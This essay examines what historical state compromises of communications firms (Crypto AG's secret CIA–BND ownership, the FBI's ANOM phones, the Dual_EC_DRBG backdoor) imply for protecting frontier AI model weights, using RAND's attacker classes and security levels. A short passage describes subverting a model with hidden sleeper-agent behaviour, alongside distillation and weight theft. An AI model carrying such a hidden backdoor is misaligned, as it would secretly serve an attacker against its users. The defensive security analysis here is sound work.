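# What secret state compromises of communications firms imply for the security of frontier AI model weights

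## Model weights, the states that want them, and how their protection is rated

Intelligence and police agencies have long sought secret access to firms that people trust with their communications. They have bought firms, weakened their encryption, broken into their networks, recruited their employees and served them with secret legal orders. This history, part of which stayed secret for decades, is relevant to frontier labs such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which train the most capable AI models. These labs hold files and run systems that many governments have reason to want, and outsiders cannot easily check how well the labs guard them.

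The most valuable of those files contain model weights, the numbers that hold a model's abilities. A developer starts with a network of billions of adjustable numbers and trains it on text, images and other data, repeatedly adjusting the numbers to improve the model's predictions until they reach their final values. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the American research organisation RAND, is the standard work on protecting them. It puts the weights of a frontier model in the terabytes, which is large for a secret but still fits on a few ordinary disks.

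### Why one copy is a lasting loss

Training a model costs far more than running it, and most of the worry about theft follows from that gap. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, against an estimated running cost of less than half a cent per thousand tokens (word fragments; a thousand make about 750 words). Those models are old now, but the gap remains. A thief skips the data collection, the failed experiments and the training run. Besides the weights, the thief needs hardware and the model's architecture, the plan for how the numbers fit together, which an expert may be able to infer from the weights. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on national dependence on frontier AI, notes that the Chinese lab Moonshot recommends running its Kimi K3 on sixty-four or more accelerators, the specialised chips used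 for AI models. Most hobbyists probably couldn't run a model of this size, but a state could.

Copying also differs from most theft because the lab keeps its file and may never learn that a second one exists. If it does learn, it has no real remedy, because it cannot alter the weights on somebody else's disks or switch them off. A firm that loses an encryption key, by contrast, can issue a new one to protect future messages. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that the risks from weights developers publish deliberately spread "internationally and irreversibly", and that users can remove the safeguards fairly easily. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) extends these concerns to stolen weights, and adds that a thief would face none of the reputational, legal or commercial pressures that push a company to deploy its model with care.

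RAND counts at least one, and arguably two, of the most capable models of their day as having leaked irreversibly by early 2024. One was a language model from Meta and the other was from the French firm Mistral. Both developers had already given the models to outside users, so the leaks didn't require a break-in at the developer. They are therefore compatible with the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which found no confirmed public case of weight theft as of December 2025. That finding is only weak evidence that no theft has happened. A state with a secret copy has good reason to keep quiet about it, and many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said the vast majority of the top-tier state attacks they knew of had never become public.

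A stolen model loses value over time because it stays the same while its rivals improve. Banerjee argues in *Why Steal Model Weights?* that stolen weights also add little value if openly published models trail the frontier by only a couple of months. This argument is weaker for a model that its lab has not yet released.

Labs cannot simply lock the file in a vault, because they use it all day. RAND lists five settings in which a lab has to protect its weights:

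- the training cluster that produces them
- the research environment, where staff adapt and study finished models
- internal deployment, where the company uses the model for its own work
- the serving clusters that answer customers over the internet
- installations at another organisation that runs the model independently

Labs also rent much of their computing from cloud companies, so the weights often sit on machines that those companies' employees maintain. Training leaves behind intermediate versions of the weights, backups accumulate, and a researcher may make a temporary copy and forget about it.

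### What a state might want from a lab

States are unlikely to steal model weights for money. Banerjee argues that a state selling access to a stolen model would have to compete on price with the lab that built it, and that publishing the weights would harm the state diplomatically. The post is short and, Banerjee says, hastily written, but the reasoning is sound. Banerjee sees more value in a model that a lab uses internally and has not released. If such a model speeds up AI research several times over, a lagging country could use it in its own programme. A state might also want a model with the safeguards trained away, for mass surveillance or weapons development.

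Weights reveal a model's architecture but little else about how the lab built it. That know-how is a separate target, and in some ways an easier one, since a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can give it away, as Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues point out in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026). Distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, is another way to obtain a model's abilities, and it doesn't require access to the weights. In September 2026 three US agencies warned that six China-based firms had used it on an industrial scale against Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). This clearly shows demand for the abilities of American models, which could motivate theft of the weights, but a firm can satisfy part of that demand without breaking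 in.

A state with secret access to an AI lab might want to read what passes through the lab's systems, namely the questions and documents that customers send and the staff's messages, code and plans. It may have no interest in copying the weights. Such a state wants to stay inside for as long as possible, because new material arrives every day. Agencies that targeted communications firms mostly wanted this kind of continuing access.

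Finally, a state might want to alter a model without anyone noticing. *AI Integrity* (2026) distinguishes sabotage, which degrades a model's capabilities, from subversion, which embeds hidden behaviour so that the model advances the attacker's interests, "akin to a sleeper agent". The paper gives as its reason for concern that over 60% of US federal employees now use AI daily. A subverted model could work normally for almost everyone, much as a cipher machine with a backdoor (a hidden weakness that those who know of it can exploit) still produces text that looks scrambled.

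A defence against one kind of access may do nothing against another. A cap on how fast data can leave a building makes it harder to copy terabytes, but it hardly hinders someone who reads a few hundred chosen conversations, and it does not stop someone from tampering with a model during training. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers*, a design for facilities that run finished models, therefore aims to protect the confidentiality and integrity of both the weights and the data that users send and receive.

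### RAND's attacker classes and security levels

*Securing AI Model Weights* covers only the theft of weights, not tampering or the reading of users' data, so a good rating on its scale does not show that a lab is safe from either of those. It draws on interviews with 32 experts, including 14 senior staff of frontier labs and six government security specialists, and compares their answers with the published record of attacks.

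From this RAND compiled 38 attack vectors, meaning ways for an attacker to get at the weights or closer to them. A vector made the list if the researchers found a real attack that had used it, if most of the experts who commented thought it new but likely, or if several experts vouched for real uses that nobody had made public. The vectors fall into nine categories:

| Category | Vectors | Example |
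|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | Exploiting a zero-day, a software flaw unknown to the maker |
| Compromising credentials | 4 | Tricking an employee into giving up a password |
| Undermining the access-control system | 4 | A backdoor in an encryption product |
| Bypassing the main security system | 3 | Finding a less secure copy |
| Attacks specific to AI | 5 | Distillation |
| Unusual access to data or networks | 3 | Wiretaps |
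| Physical access | 7 | A break-in or, at the extreme, a military takeover |
| Supply chain | 3 | Compromising a supplier |
| Human intelligence | 5 | Bribery, or placing a job candidate |

Spending on one category does not make up for a gap in another. The experts also scored, from 1 to 5, how feasible each vector would be for attackers of different strengths targeting an average technology company. By their scores, eight vectors were likely infeasible for criminals and insiders (employees or contractors who misuse legitimate access) but feasible for states. The experts agreed much more closely about weak attackers than about strong ones.

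RAND defined five classes of attacker "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, each by the largest operation it covers. Each class has a matching security level, SL1 to SL5, meant to stop attackers in that class. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprinted both sets of definitions in July 2026.

| Class | Typical attacker | People and time | Budget for the operation | Level meant to stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
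| OC1 | Amateurs | One person with limited expertise, several days | Up to $1,000 | SL1 |
| OC2 | Professional opportunists | One capable professional, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | SL2 |
| OC3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months; insiders have fewer resources but start with access | Up to $1 million | SL3 |
| OC4 | Leading state agencies, standard operations | 100 specialists, one year | Up to $10 million | SL4 |
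| OC5 | The most capable states, top-priority operations | 1,000 specialists, several years | Up to $1 billion | SL5 |

The 1,000 people in an OC5 operation include experts in hacking, in running human sources and in physical operations, whose skills are years ahead of anything public. They can use infrastructure and access that their state has built up over decades, including the ability to intercept communications networks. They also have legal cover at home for acts that would send criminals to prison. This class includes only the few operations that the strongest states rank highest. The same states can mount more than 100 OC4 operations a year.

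The higher levels are defined more cautiously. An SL1 system "can likely thwart" amateurs, while an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most" top-priority state operations. Each level includes everything below it and has a benchmark, which lists the measures that the experts considered the likely minimum. SL2 consists mainly of ordinary good practice applied everywhere and does not cover insiders. SL3 covers insiders and includes two independent layers of defence, while SL4 includes four and SL5 eight. In 2024 RAND judged that nobody could yet protect an internet-connected model against the most capable attackers, and that the missing measures might take around five years to develop and deploy.

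The upper levels deserve less confidence than the lower ones. Some experts thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others claimed that no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. There is also a commercial interest, since one of the authors came from Pattern Labs, a security company now called Irregular that sells testing and auditing to frontier labs, as Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) disclose in *AI Security Priorities*. But concern about states extends well beyond that company. When Gekker and colleagues asked leaders in industry, government and civil society to rank priorities for AI security, a national strategy to deter state theft or sabotage of AI assets ranked first in importance.

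RAND's scale has not been replaced. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a developer that promises security measures drawn from the RAND report. In December 2026 the Financial Times used the scale to report that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below SL3, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026).

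The scale is least suited to threats from a lab's home state, meaning the government with legal power over it. Most of the analysis assumes a foreign state that tries to copy the weights undetected, whereas a home state may be able to demand them by law. RAND also warns that labs will find it significantly harder to protect weights in countries whose intelligence services have a history of operating domestically.

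### Why communications firms are a useful comparison

RAND's list of real attacks already includes examples from the communications industry. Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of cipher machines that the CIA and German intelligence secretly owned, appears twice, once as a backdoor and once as a supply-chain attack. A government that bought a cipher machine could not easily tell, by using it, whether the maker had weakened it. Similarly, someone who uses an AI model cannot tell whether a third party reads the conversation or has altered the model, and the public cannot tell whether a lab still has the only copy of its weights. A firm like Crypto AG is a trusted vendor, meaning that its customers rely on it to keep their communications secret and cannot easily check that it does. One successful compromise, meaning secret access to the firm's product, systems or staff, can expose all of its customers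 at once.

The communications cases are a closer parallel to reading users' data or altering a model than to copying weights. Agencies used communications firms to reach other people's messages, and a firm that knew about the arrangement had no reason to resist. Weights are the lab's own property, and it has strong commercial reasons to defend them. The older cases are still evidence of how long agencies will wait, how much they will spend, and what they will do to a private company, sometimes one in a friendly country.

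Stories about spies and technology companies are common and often wrong, so the comparison includes only well-documented operations where officials have confirmed an agency's involvement or there is strong evidence of it. For example, RAND's appendix mentions a Russian cryptographic standard whose structure has led people to hypothesise a backdoor, but the comparison excludes it because the backdoor is only suspected.

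The evidence for the cases that pass varies in quality. Court records, official inquiries and admissions by a government or the firm itself count as confirmation. A leaked document, if genuine, shows what an agency wrote for its own readers, which can include boasts and unrealized plans. A press report based on unnamed officials is harder to check than official confirmation or a leaked document. A claim supported only by a leak or a press report needs that label wherever it appears. RAND makes a similar distinction, stating the secret ownership of Crypto AG as fact but writing that "reports allege" an NSA backdoor in Dual_EC_DRBG, a generator of the random numbers that encryption needs. One case often needs more than one label, because a court may have confirmed what an agency did while only a newspaper has explained why.

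## Crypto AG, ANOM and other firms secretly owned or run by agencies

An agency that owns a trusted vendor can decide what the firm builds and which customer gets which version, so it doesn't need to break in. A front company is a firm that looks independent but that an agency secretly controls. Crypto AG became one in 1970, after its founder had cooperated with American intelligence for almost twenty years. The FBI controlled ANOM, which sold encrypted phones to criminals, almost from its first sale.

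### From a handshake to a purchase

Boris Hagelin, a Swedish engineer, made his fortune in the Second World War by selling the US Army the design of a hand-cranked cipher machine, the M-209. After the war he moved his business from Sweden to neutral Switzerland and developed a stronger machine, the CX-52. This worried American codebreakers, who could read most of the world's encrypted traffic largely because most countries used Hagelin's older equipment.

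Their link to Hagelin was William Friedman, the leading American cryptologist of the day and a friend of his since the 1930s. According to an internal CIA history, the two men shook hands on a first agreement over dinner in Washington in 1951. Hagelin would sell his best machines only to countries the United States approved and weaker ones to the rest. In return, he would get as much as $700,000 up front to make up for lost sales. Greg Miller of The Washington Post drew on that history in an investigation that the Daily Herald also ran as *For decades, CIA read encrypted communications of allies and adversaries*.

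Crypto Museum's *Operation RUBICON*, by two Dutch researchers who advised the journalists on technical matters, gives a messier account. US committees twice rejected Friedman's proposals because they did not trust Hagelin, and nobody put a deal in writing. Hagelin behaved as if there were a deal anyway, and even sent Friedman a CX-52 prototype to examine. The Americans could also threaten to ruin his market by releasing surplus M-209s. Hagelin still covertly sold 347 of the new machines to countries on the forbidden list in 1957, when unsold stock was piling up.

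In November 1960 the CIA replaced the understanding with a written licensing agreement. It paid Hagelin a lump sum ($855,000 in Miller's account, $600,000 in the museum's) and a yearly retainer, and later added money for marketing to help Crypto win government contracts over its competitors. The agencies also agreed to rewrite the instruction manuals so that different customers would learn different ideas of safe use. Until the mid-1960s, the aim was mostly to keep good encryption away from certain countries. Then electronic circuits began to replace gears. Hagelin's engineers had almost no experience with them, and the US National Security Agency (NSA) offered to design the inner workings of the firm's first electronic machine. From then on, Crypto sold equipment whose encryption an intelligence agency had deliberately made breakable.

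Hagelin was in his seventies, and the CIA feared that he might die or sell to someone else. In 1967 French intelligence offered to buy the company jointly with West Germany, and Hagelin told the CIA about the offer. Two years later the Germans asked the Americans to join, and the CIA agreed on condition that the French stayed out. The BND, West Germany's foreign intelligence service, could not cover its half of the price from its own budget. It turned to the electronics group Siemens, which agreed to become co-owner but backed out in December 1969. The chancellor's intelligence coordinator eventually raised the money.

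The BND took over Crypto AG's shares on 4 June 1970, and a memorandum of 12 June gave the CIA half of them. Miller puts the price at about $5.75 million, and Crypto Museum puts it at 25 million Swiss francs, which it converts to about $7 million. At the 1970 exchange rate, those francs were worth roughly $5.8 million, so the two accounts probably describe the same price.

According to the museum's reconstruction, the buyers hid behind a Liechtenstein holding company that owned Crypto AG. The holding company was itself owned through bearer documents, which name no owner and belong to whoever holds them. The Liechtenstein law firm that administered it dealt with a German trust company and believed that company was the owner. The trust company believed it was acting for the German government's property administration, which was covering for the BND. None of these intermediaries knew about the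 CIA. The lawyers may have guessed something, though, because the BND's own history says they earned their annual fee "less for the extensive work but more for their silence and acceptance". If anyone asked too many questions, Siemens was to pose as the owner, which was believable because it already advised Crypto on its products.

### How the agencies controlled the machines

Only one member of the new board, the managing director Sture Nyberg, knew of the CIA's involvement. The next two chief executives, Heinz Wagner and Michael Grupe, also knew who the owners were. Most of the workforce, which grew to more than 250 in the 1970s, did not. Salesmen travelled the world with rigged machines they believed were secure. The CIA and the BND held the real board meetings between themselves, with the CIA working from a secret base in Munich. They split the profits each year, and the BND handed over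 the American share in cash in an underground car park.

A cipher machine of this period produced a long stream of characters that it mixed with the message. The recipient's machine, set to the same key, produced the same stream and removed it. The message was safe as long as nobody else could predict the stream. Peter Jenks, an analyst at the NSA, saw that an electronic circuit could produce a stream that looked random but repeated itself often enough for the agency's computers to find the pattern. The machines generally did not give away their keys, although the journalist Wayne Madsen suggested in 1998 that they did. By the museum's account, only one voice device gave away its key. The agencies still had to intercept each message and use computing power to break it, but this sometimes took seconds when it might otherwise have taken months.

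The designs reached Crypto as outside advice. The German cipher authority passed its wishes to Siemens, whose advisory board passed them on to Crypto's engineers. NSA specialists visited the factory as consultants from a cover company called Intercom Associates. Intercom also supplied algorithms to Motorola, which built them into products for Crypto. When management rejected an engineer's algorithm, the engineer would see only that an external partner had supplied another one, and often that it was weaker.

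Crypto made at least two versions of each product, a secure one for friendly governments and one for the rest whose messages the agencies could read. At first, all NATO members, Sweden and Switzerland were entitled to the secure version. The NSA kept removing allies from the list, including Spain, Greece, Italy and Turkey, over the BND's repeated objections. A former BND director complained in the German history that the Americans treated allies like Third World countries.

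By the late 1970s the engineers had become so suspicious that the agencies wanted an expert of their own inside the firm. With help from Swedish intelligence they found Kjell-Ove Widman, a Swedish mathematics professor. In 1979 he came to Munich for what looked like a job interview with Crypto and Siemens, and two men took him aside and told him who really owned the company. He agreed on the spot to help and became the firm's scientific adviser. The CIA history calls him the "irreplaceable man". He met the NSA and its German counterpart every six weeks and brought the new designs back to Zug, where his academic reputation discouraged colleagues from arguing with him. According to the BND history, a rigged algorithm had to be "undetectable by usual statistical tests" and, if somebody found the weakness, it had to look like a mistake by the firm or the user.

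### What the agencies read, and from whom

According to the agencies' own documents, Crypto machines at times, including in the 1980s, accounted for about 40 percent of the foreign government messages that the NSA decoded. In 1977 the NSA was reading about 57 percent of the enciphered messages it intercepted, and estimated that without its hold on Crypto it would have read 29 percent or less. In 1988 it decrypted 19,000 Iranian messages, 80 to 90 percent of Iran's total. People who worked for the agencies and were proud of the operation wrote these histories, which are not always reliable on detail. For instance, the CIA history credits American intelligence with helping Britain in the Falklands War of 1982, whereas Crypto Museum reports that the NSA refused to help and that the Dutch navy showed the British how to read Argentina's messages.

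Published counts of the countries involved range from 60 to 120 because some count buyers and others count targets. The highest, more than 120, appears in Miller's article and in Nehring (2020), in *How did US and Germany spy on world leaders?*. It includes every country that bought Crypto equipment, even friendly ones with secure machines. Kornbluh (2020), of the National Security Archive, writes of espionage on more than 100 nations, but this is also a count of buyers. The museum lists 62 states and the United Nations as targets named in the agencies' documents, and calls the list probably incomplete. For the late 1980s alone, it lists 29 targets that used the firm's machines. The lower figures are a better guide to how many governments had their messages read. Some countries bought rigged machines without using them. When a large sale to Nigeria produced no intelligence for two years,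 a company representative visited and found the machines in a warehouse, still in their packaging.

The Soviet Union and China never became customers, because they suspected the firm's Western ties.

### Warnings that did not end it

Customers repeatedly found weaknesses in Crypto AG's machines. By 1976 Italy and Egypt had noticed that the first electronic machine was weak, and in 1978 Yugoslavia showed two Crypto employees that it could break another model. The firm usually responded with an improved algorithm that the NSA had designed to be harder to break but that it could still break itself. In 1979 the Argentine navy discovered a flaw in the newest series and summoned Wagner to Buenos Aires. It accepted the replacement he offered, but according to the museum it really wanted help reading its neighbours' messages. After the Falklands War Argentina complained again, and Widman said that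 the enemy had broken only an old voice scrambler and that the main product was still unbreakable. The CIA history calls this a bluff and says that it worked.

The engineers came closer to the truth. Peter Frutiger, the head of research and development, repaired weak algorithms for customers who complained, including Syria, whose messages the NSA suddenly could not read. Wagner fired him in March 1977, which angered the Americans, who would have preferred to keep him on the payroll. Frutiger said in 2020 that he had known about the operation, had cooperated with it and had left for reasons of conscience. Two years after the firing, another engineer, Jürg Spörndli, worked out that a hundred characters of known text were enough to break the firm's leading machine. His colleague Mengia Caflisch designed an algorithm so strong that the NSA worried it could not break it. By the time management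 noticed, the factory had put the algorithm into fifty machines, which the firm sold to banks. To calm the researchers, Wagner told a few of them that Crypto "was not entirely free to do what it wanted". They assumed, partly correctly, that he meant restrictions by the German government.

In 1977 Crypto's former head of research and development, evidently Frutiger, told the Swiss federal police that the firm belonged to German and American intelligence and weakened its exports on their orders. *Fall Crypto AG* (2020), the inquiry report by the GPDel, the parliamentary delegation that oversees Switzerland's intelligence services, found that the police asked the army's signals office for help and that the office proposed testing a suspect machine from abroad. Getting hold of one took until 1982. A year later the office concluded that it could neither prove nor rule out tampering, although the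 circuits did not match the user documentation. No records show that the police did anything further.

The greatest danger to the operation came from Iran. In March 1992 Iran arrested Hans Bühler, one of Crypto's best salesmen, on a visit to Tehran and held him for nine months. Miller writes that Iran was acting on old suspicions about Crypto's machines. According to the museum, the CIA later concluded that Iran had probably wanted a bargaining chip for an Iranian whom Switzerland had arrested. Bühler did not know who really owned the company. Crypto paid $1 million for his release. The BND secretly provided the money because the White House would not let the CIA contribute. Back home, Bühler began to suspect that his interrogators knew more about his employer than he did. Crypto fired him, and he went to the press.

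Swiss television broadcast his account in March 1994, together with an interview with Frutiger, whose identity it concealed. Grupe denied on air what he knew to be true. The federal police questioned Bühler and 20 other people with ties to the company, only two of whom could describe any tampering. They traced its ownership as far as a Liechtenstein foundation with West German capital, and closed the case in May 1995 without a conclusive result. In 1997, at the company's request, they gave it a letter summarising the outcome.

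In December 1995 the Baltimore Sun reported on the minutes of a 1975 meeting at Motorola, which listed an NSA cryptographer among the participants. Der Spiegel published a similar story the following year. Crypto AG called the allegations "pure invention".

At least half a dozen countries, including Argentina, Italy and Saudi Arabia, cancelled or suspended contracts after the Bühler affair. Iran, which had jailed Bühler, resumed buying almost at once, and many other governments never got round to replacing their machines. Changing suppliers did not always protect a government either. Some years before the affair, Egypt had moved its business to Mils Electronic, an Austrian firm that the BND also controlled, according to leaked documents.

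### Germany's exit and the end of the company

The Bühler affair ended the partnership. The Cold War was over, and the German government feared outrage if its European neighbours learned that it had helped to spy on them. The company had also stopped making money. The two agencies settled the terms in the second half of 1993. The CIA paid about $17 million for the German half and became the sole owner on 30 June 1994. One BND officer later said that the Americans then changed some algorithms so that Germany could no longer read messages encrypted with them.

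Demand for Crypto AG's products was shrinking because good encryption had become available as ordinary software, and the CIA kept the firm in business with infusions of money. By 2018 little was left worth keeping, and the owners broke the company up. Its managers bought the part that served the Swiss government, and a Swedish entrepreneur, Andreas Linde, bought the brand and the international business. Crypto Museum's *Crypto AG* dates the formal liquidation of the old company to 31 October 2019, when the public still did not know who had owned it.

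### The exposure of 2020 and the Swiss inquiry

On 11 February 2020 The Washington Post and the German broadcaster ZDF, working with the Swiss broadcaster SRF, revealed the secret ownership of Crypto AG. Somebody had given the journalists the CIA's 96-page history, finished in 2004, and a German oral history from 2008, on condition that they publish only excerpts. The security writer Bruce Schneier pointed out in *Crypto AG Was Owned by the CIA* (Schneier on Security, 2020) that people had long known of the backdoors, though the details were new. The ownership still mattered because customers had heard for decades that the machines might be weak, and the firm had always been able to blame an error or a bitter former employee.

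The two agencies declined to comment, so at first the case rested on a leak whose authenticity officials did not dispute. The GPDel inquiry later provided stronger evidence. It questioned 32 current and former federal employees and obtained the CIA history from Swiss intelligence, along with further information that left it in no doubt that the document was genuine, though it found errors in what the Americans had written about Switzerland. Much of the inquiry's evidence came from operational files that the intelligence service had stored in a converted army bunker. The service's current director had been in office for more than a year before he learned that the files existed.

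The files showed that Switzerland's foreign intelligence service had known since autumn 1993 that American and German agencies owned Crypto AG and that the company exported weak devices. The service told nobody and collected technical details so that it could read the weak machines' traffic itself, and later did this with American consent. When the federal police were investigating the company in the Bühler affair, the service told them it had no evidence of foreign agencies behind the company. The inquiry found that the service had no authority to put its own interests above a criminal investigation.

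Usually only the head of the service and one or two others knew the secret. In 2017 staff explained it to the director, who refused to accept a written note about it. No defence minister heard of it until August 2019. The inquiry judged the cooperation with the Americans lawful, because Swiss law let the service use a company jointly with a foreign agency to spy on other countries. It also concluded that the Swiss authorities shared responsibility for what Crypto AG had done. Philippe Bauer, a member of the delegation, told Swissinfo that the decrypted messages had also helped Switzerland, notably when Libya was holding Swiss hostages.

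The revelations first hurt people who had probably done nothing wrong. The Swiss government suspended the general export licence of Linde's new company, a decision the inquiry later called unjustified. In July 2020 the company announced that it would lay off 83 of its 85 employees.

### Other firms in the same market

*Operation RUBICON* cites BND sources for a policy of approaching every other new firm that wanted to sell encryption equipment. Firms that cooperated got help with algorithms and export licences, while those that refused might face a smear campaign. The museum lists Omnisec, another Swiss firm, as owned by the CIA, and more than a dozen others, including Siemens, Philips and Motorola, as under some degree of control. For most of these, the only evidence is the leaked documents and former officers' recollections, and "control" may mean anything from ownership to an occasional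 favour. Gretag, Crypto AG's main Swiss rival, refused to cooperate for decades, and messages encrypted on its machines stayed largely unreadable.

Omnisec is the best supported of these cases, at least where its products are concerned. The GPDel learned that a Swiss manufacturer other than Crypto had sold insecure devices to the federal government and two large companies, and in November 2020 SRF identified it as Omnisec. *The report of a Swiss investigation into the case of Crypto AG* (2020), which translates the inquiry's summary into English and adds later findings, lists the bank UBS and Switzerland's secret services among the buyers. The GPDel was reassured that Swiss officials could inspect equipment made in Switzerland, but officials found the flaw in Omnisec's devices only after buying them.

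It is hard to imagine an agency secretly buying a frontier lab the way Crypto AG was bought. Crypto AG had about 180 employees and a single owner who wanted to retire, and it cost less than the government would now spend on a small office building. The leading labs are worth hundreds of billions of dollars and have many investors who expect to see accounts. The labs' smaller suppliers are closer to Crypto AG's size, and fewer people ask who owns them.

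### ANOM

The FBI helped create ANOM rather than buying an established business. In 2018 it dismantled Phantom Secure, a Canadian company that sold encrypted phones to criminals. Agents then noticed the users moving to other networks and decided to set up their own service, as Corder, Perry and Spagat reported for the Associated Press. According to an FBI affidavit made public in 2021, an informant who had distributed Phantom Secure phones was already developing a new one. The informant offered it to the bureau, along with an introduction to distributors whom criminals trusted. In return, the FBI paid the informant $120,000 plus expenses, and the informant could hope for a lighter sentence, as Criminal Legal News notes.

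The ANOM phone had one working app, a messenger disguised as a calculator. The app encrypted messages as advertised, but a hidden routine sent a copy of each one to a separate server and then to the FBI. The encryption still protected users from everyone else. Customers paid for the phones, at about $1,700 for six months in the United States, according to Courthouse News.

Australian police ran the first trial in 2018, with around 50 ANOM phones. They had a court order to read the messages, but it did not allow them to share the contents with the FBI. The bureau did not want to collect the messages on American soil, where the law on intercepting domestic communications is stricter. According to American University's *Operation Trojan Shield*, a third country agreed under a legal-assistance treaty to host the server and send the messages on, and the FBI began to receive them in October 2019.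 The United States has never named this country, but the news site 404 Media identified it as Lithuania in 2023.

Police increased demand for ANOM's phones by closing its competitors, whose customers then needed new ones. By the end of the operation, criminals had sold more than 12,000 devices to over 300 criminal syndicates in more than 100 countries, according to the Department of Justice. About 9,000 were in active use. The FBI had collected 27 million messages in 45 languages. Australian police, who called the operation Ironside, say it let them disrupt 20 threats to kill people.

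The agencies shut ANOM down themselves on 7 June 2021, the day the third country's court order expired, and announced more than 800 arrests. They could then use publicity to deter criminals from trusting similar services. NPR Illinois (2021) quotes an FBI official's hope that criminals everywhere would fear that the police "may, in fact, be running their platform". The CIA, by contrast, needed to keep its role in Crypto AG secret, because it could keep reading a government's messages only while that government trusted the company's machines.

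Courts have examined ANOM far more closely than Crypto AG because the police wanted convictions. Prosecutors in San Diego charged 17 foreign nationals with distributing the phones. The United States had extradited eight of them by the time of the last guilty plea, and all eight admitted their part, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of California's *All Extradited Distributors of ANOM Hardened Encrypted Devices Plead Guilty to Racketeering*. No jury will therefore examine the FBI's methods in those eight cases.

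Defendants elsewhere have challenged the evidence. In January 2025 Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled that prosecutors could use ANOM messages in cases of serious crime, even though the Americans had kept the third country's identity secret. In Australia, defendants disputed whether the app had intercepted messages in transit, which would have required a different kind of warrant. A South Australian appeal court ruled in 2024 that it had not, and the federal parliament passed a law to the same effect while the defendants were appealing. The High Court upheld that law in October 2025.

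### The companies behind Hezbollah's pagers

Israel used front companies to sell equipment to Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group whose pagers exploded in September 2024. The pagers carried the brand of Gold Apollo, an established Taiwanese manufacturer. Gold Apollo said it had licensed its name to BAC Consulting, a company in Budapest, and that BAC was responsible for designing and producing the pagers. The Hungarian government said BAC was only a trading intermediary and had no factory in the country.

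The New York Times, citing unnamed intelligence officers, reported that BAC was an Israeli front and that at least two other shell companies hid the people behind it. BAC also had ordinary clients, which made it look like a real business. In December 2024, two retired officers of Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence agency, gave the American programme 60 Minutes a similar account. They said Mossad had hired a saleswoman whom Hezbollah already knew from Gold Apollo, and that she did not know she was working for Mossad. Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, has acknowledged approving the operation, but details of who owned the companies still come from press reports and these interviews.

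## Weakened encryption in products from RSA and Juniper

An agency can also hide a weakness in the products of a firm it does not own. It can help write the public standards that firms follow, pay a firm to favour a particular design, or have the government require that design in products it buys. The firm's managers may believe that their product is secure. The NSA and its parent, the US Defense Department, appear to have used all three methods to spread a random number generator called Dual_EC_DRBG. The generator was used in software from RSA, an American encryption company, and in firewalls from Juniper Networks, where an intruder adapted it for their own use.

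### Why encryption needs unpredictable numbers

Encrypted messages are safe only if their keys stay secret, and computers make those keys from random numbers. Because a computer follows fixed instructions, it can't easily produce large amounts of true randomness. Instead, it collects a little unpredictable data, which a random number generator expands into a long stream of numbers that look random. Anyone who can work out the generator's internal state can calculate the numbers that come next, and from them the keys. An eavesdropper who has recorded the encrypted traffic can then read it, even if the encryption method is strong.

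Customers sometimes found the weaknesses in Crypto AG's machines, but the one in Dual_EC_DRBG is harder for outsiders to exploit. The generator relies on two published constants, and whoever chooses them can arrange to know a secret number that links them. Anyone with that number can predict the generator's output. Anyone without it would have to solve a mathematical problem that, as far as is publicly known, is too hard.

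### A standard under suspicion

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) sets encryption standards for civilian US government agencies, and companies in many countries follow them. In June 2006 it approved Dual_EC_DRBG as one of four recommended random number generators. According to leaked documents quoted in Benton's *NIST Removes NSA-Tainted Algorithm From Cryptographic Standards*, the NSA "became the sole editor" of the publication that recommended them.

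People had doubts about the generator before it was approved, as Kostyuk and Landau (2022) recount in *Dueling over Dual_EC_DRBG*. The Canadian company Certicom applied for a patent on the backdoor in 2005 but did not publicise it. In March 2006 the cryptographer Kristian Gjøsteen sent NIST a paper showing that the generator's output was biased, a serious flaw in itself. NIST was still editing the standard but had stopped taking comments.

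In August 2007 two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, described the possible backdoor at a cryptography conference. They showed that whoever chose the constants could have kept the secret number, but they could not tell whether this had happened. In *Did NSA Put a Secret Backdoor in New Encryption Standard?*, Schneier was puzzled that the NSA had pushed for the generator, since a trapdoor this "public, and rather obvious" made little sense. The standard included an optional, safe procedure for generating new constants, but Schneier guessed that most firms would not use it. NIST kept recommending the generator for six more years.

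On 5 September 2013 The New York Times, The Guardian and ProPublica reported on documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor. One stated aim of the NSA's programme was to "influence policies, standards and specification for commercial public key technologies". The Times described a flaw that two Microsoft cryptographers had found in a 2006 standard, and a few days later it named the flawed generator, Dual_EC_DRBG. NIST immediately advised against using the generator. In April 2014 it dropped Dual_EC_DRBG from the draft of a revised standard, citing its own evaluation and the lack of public confidence (NIST, 2014). The final version also left it out (NIST, 2015).

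Kostyuk and Landau write that there was "strong reason to believe" that the NSA knew the secret number, but the agency has not publicly admitted it. Michael Wertheimer, a senior NSA official, later called it regrettable that the agency had kept supporting the generator after researchers found that it could contain a trapdoor, but he did not say whether the NSA had built one. The evidence therefore consists of the mathematics, which shows that a backdoor was possible, and leaked documents, which suggest that the NSA intended one.

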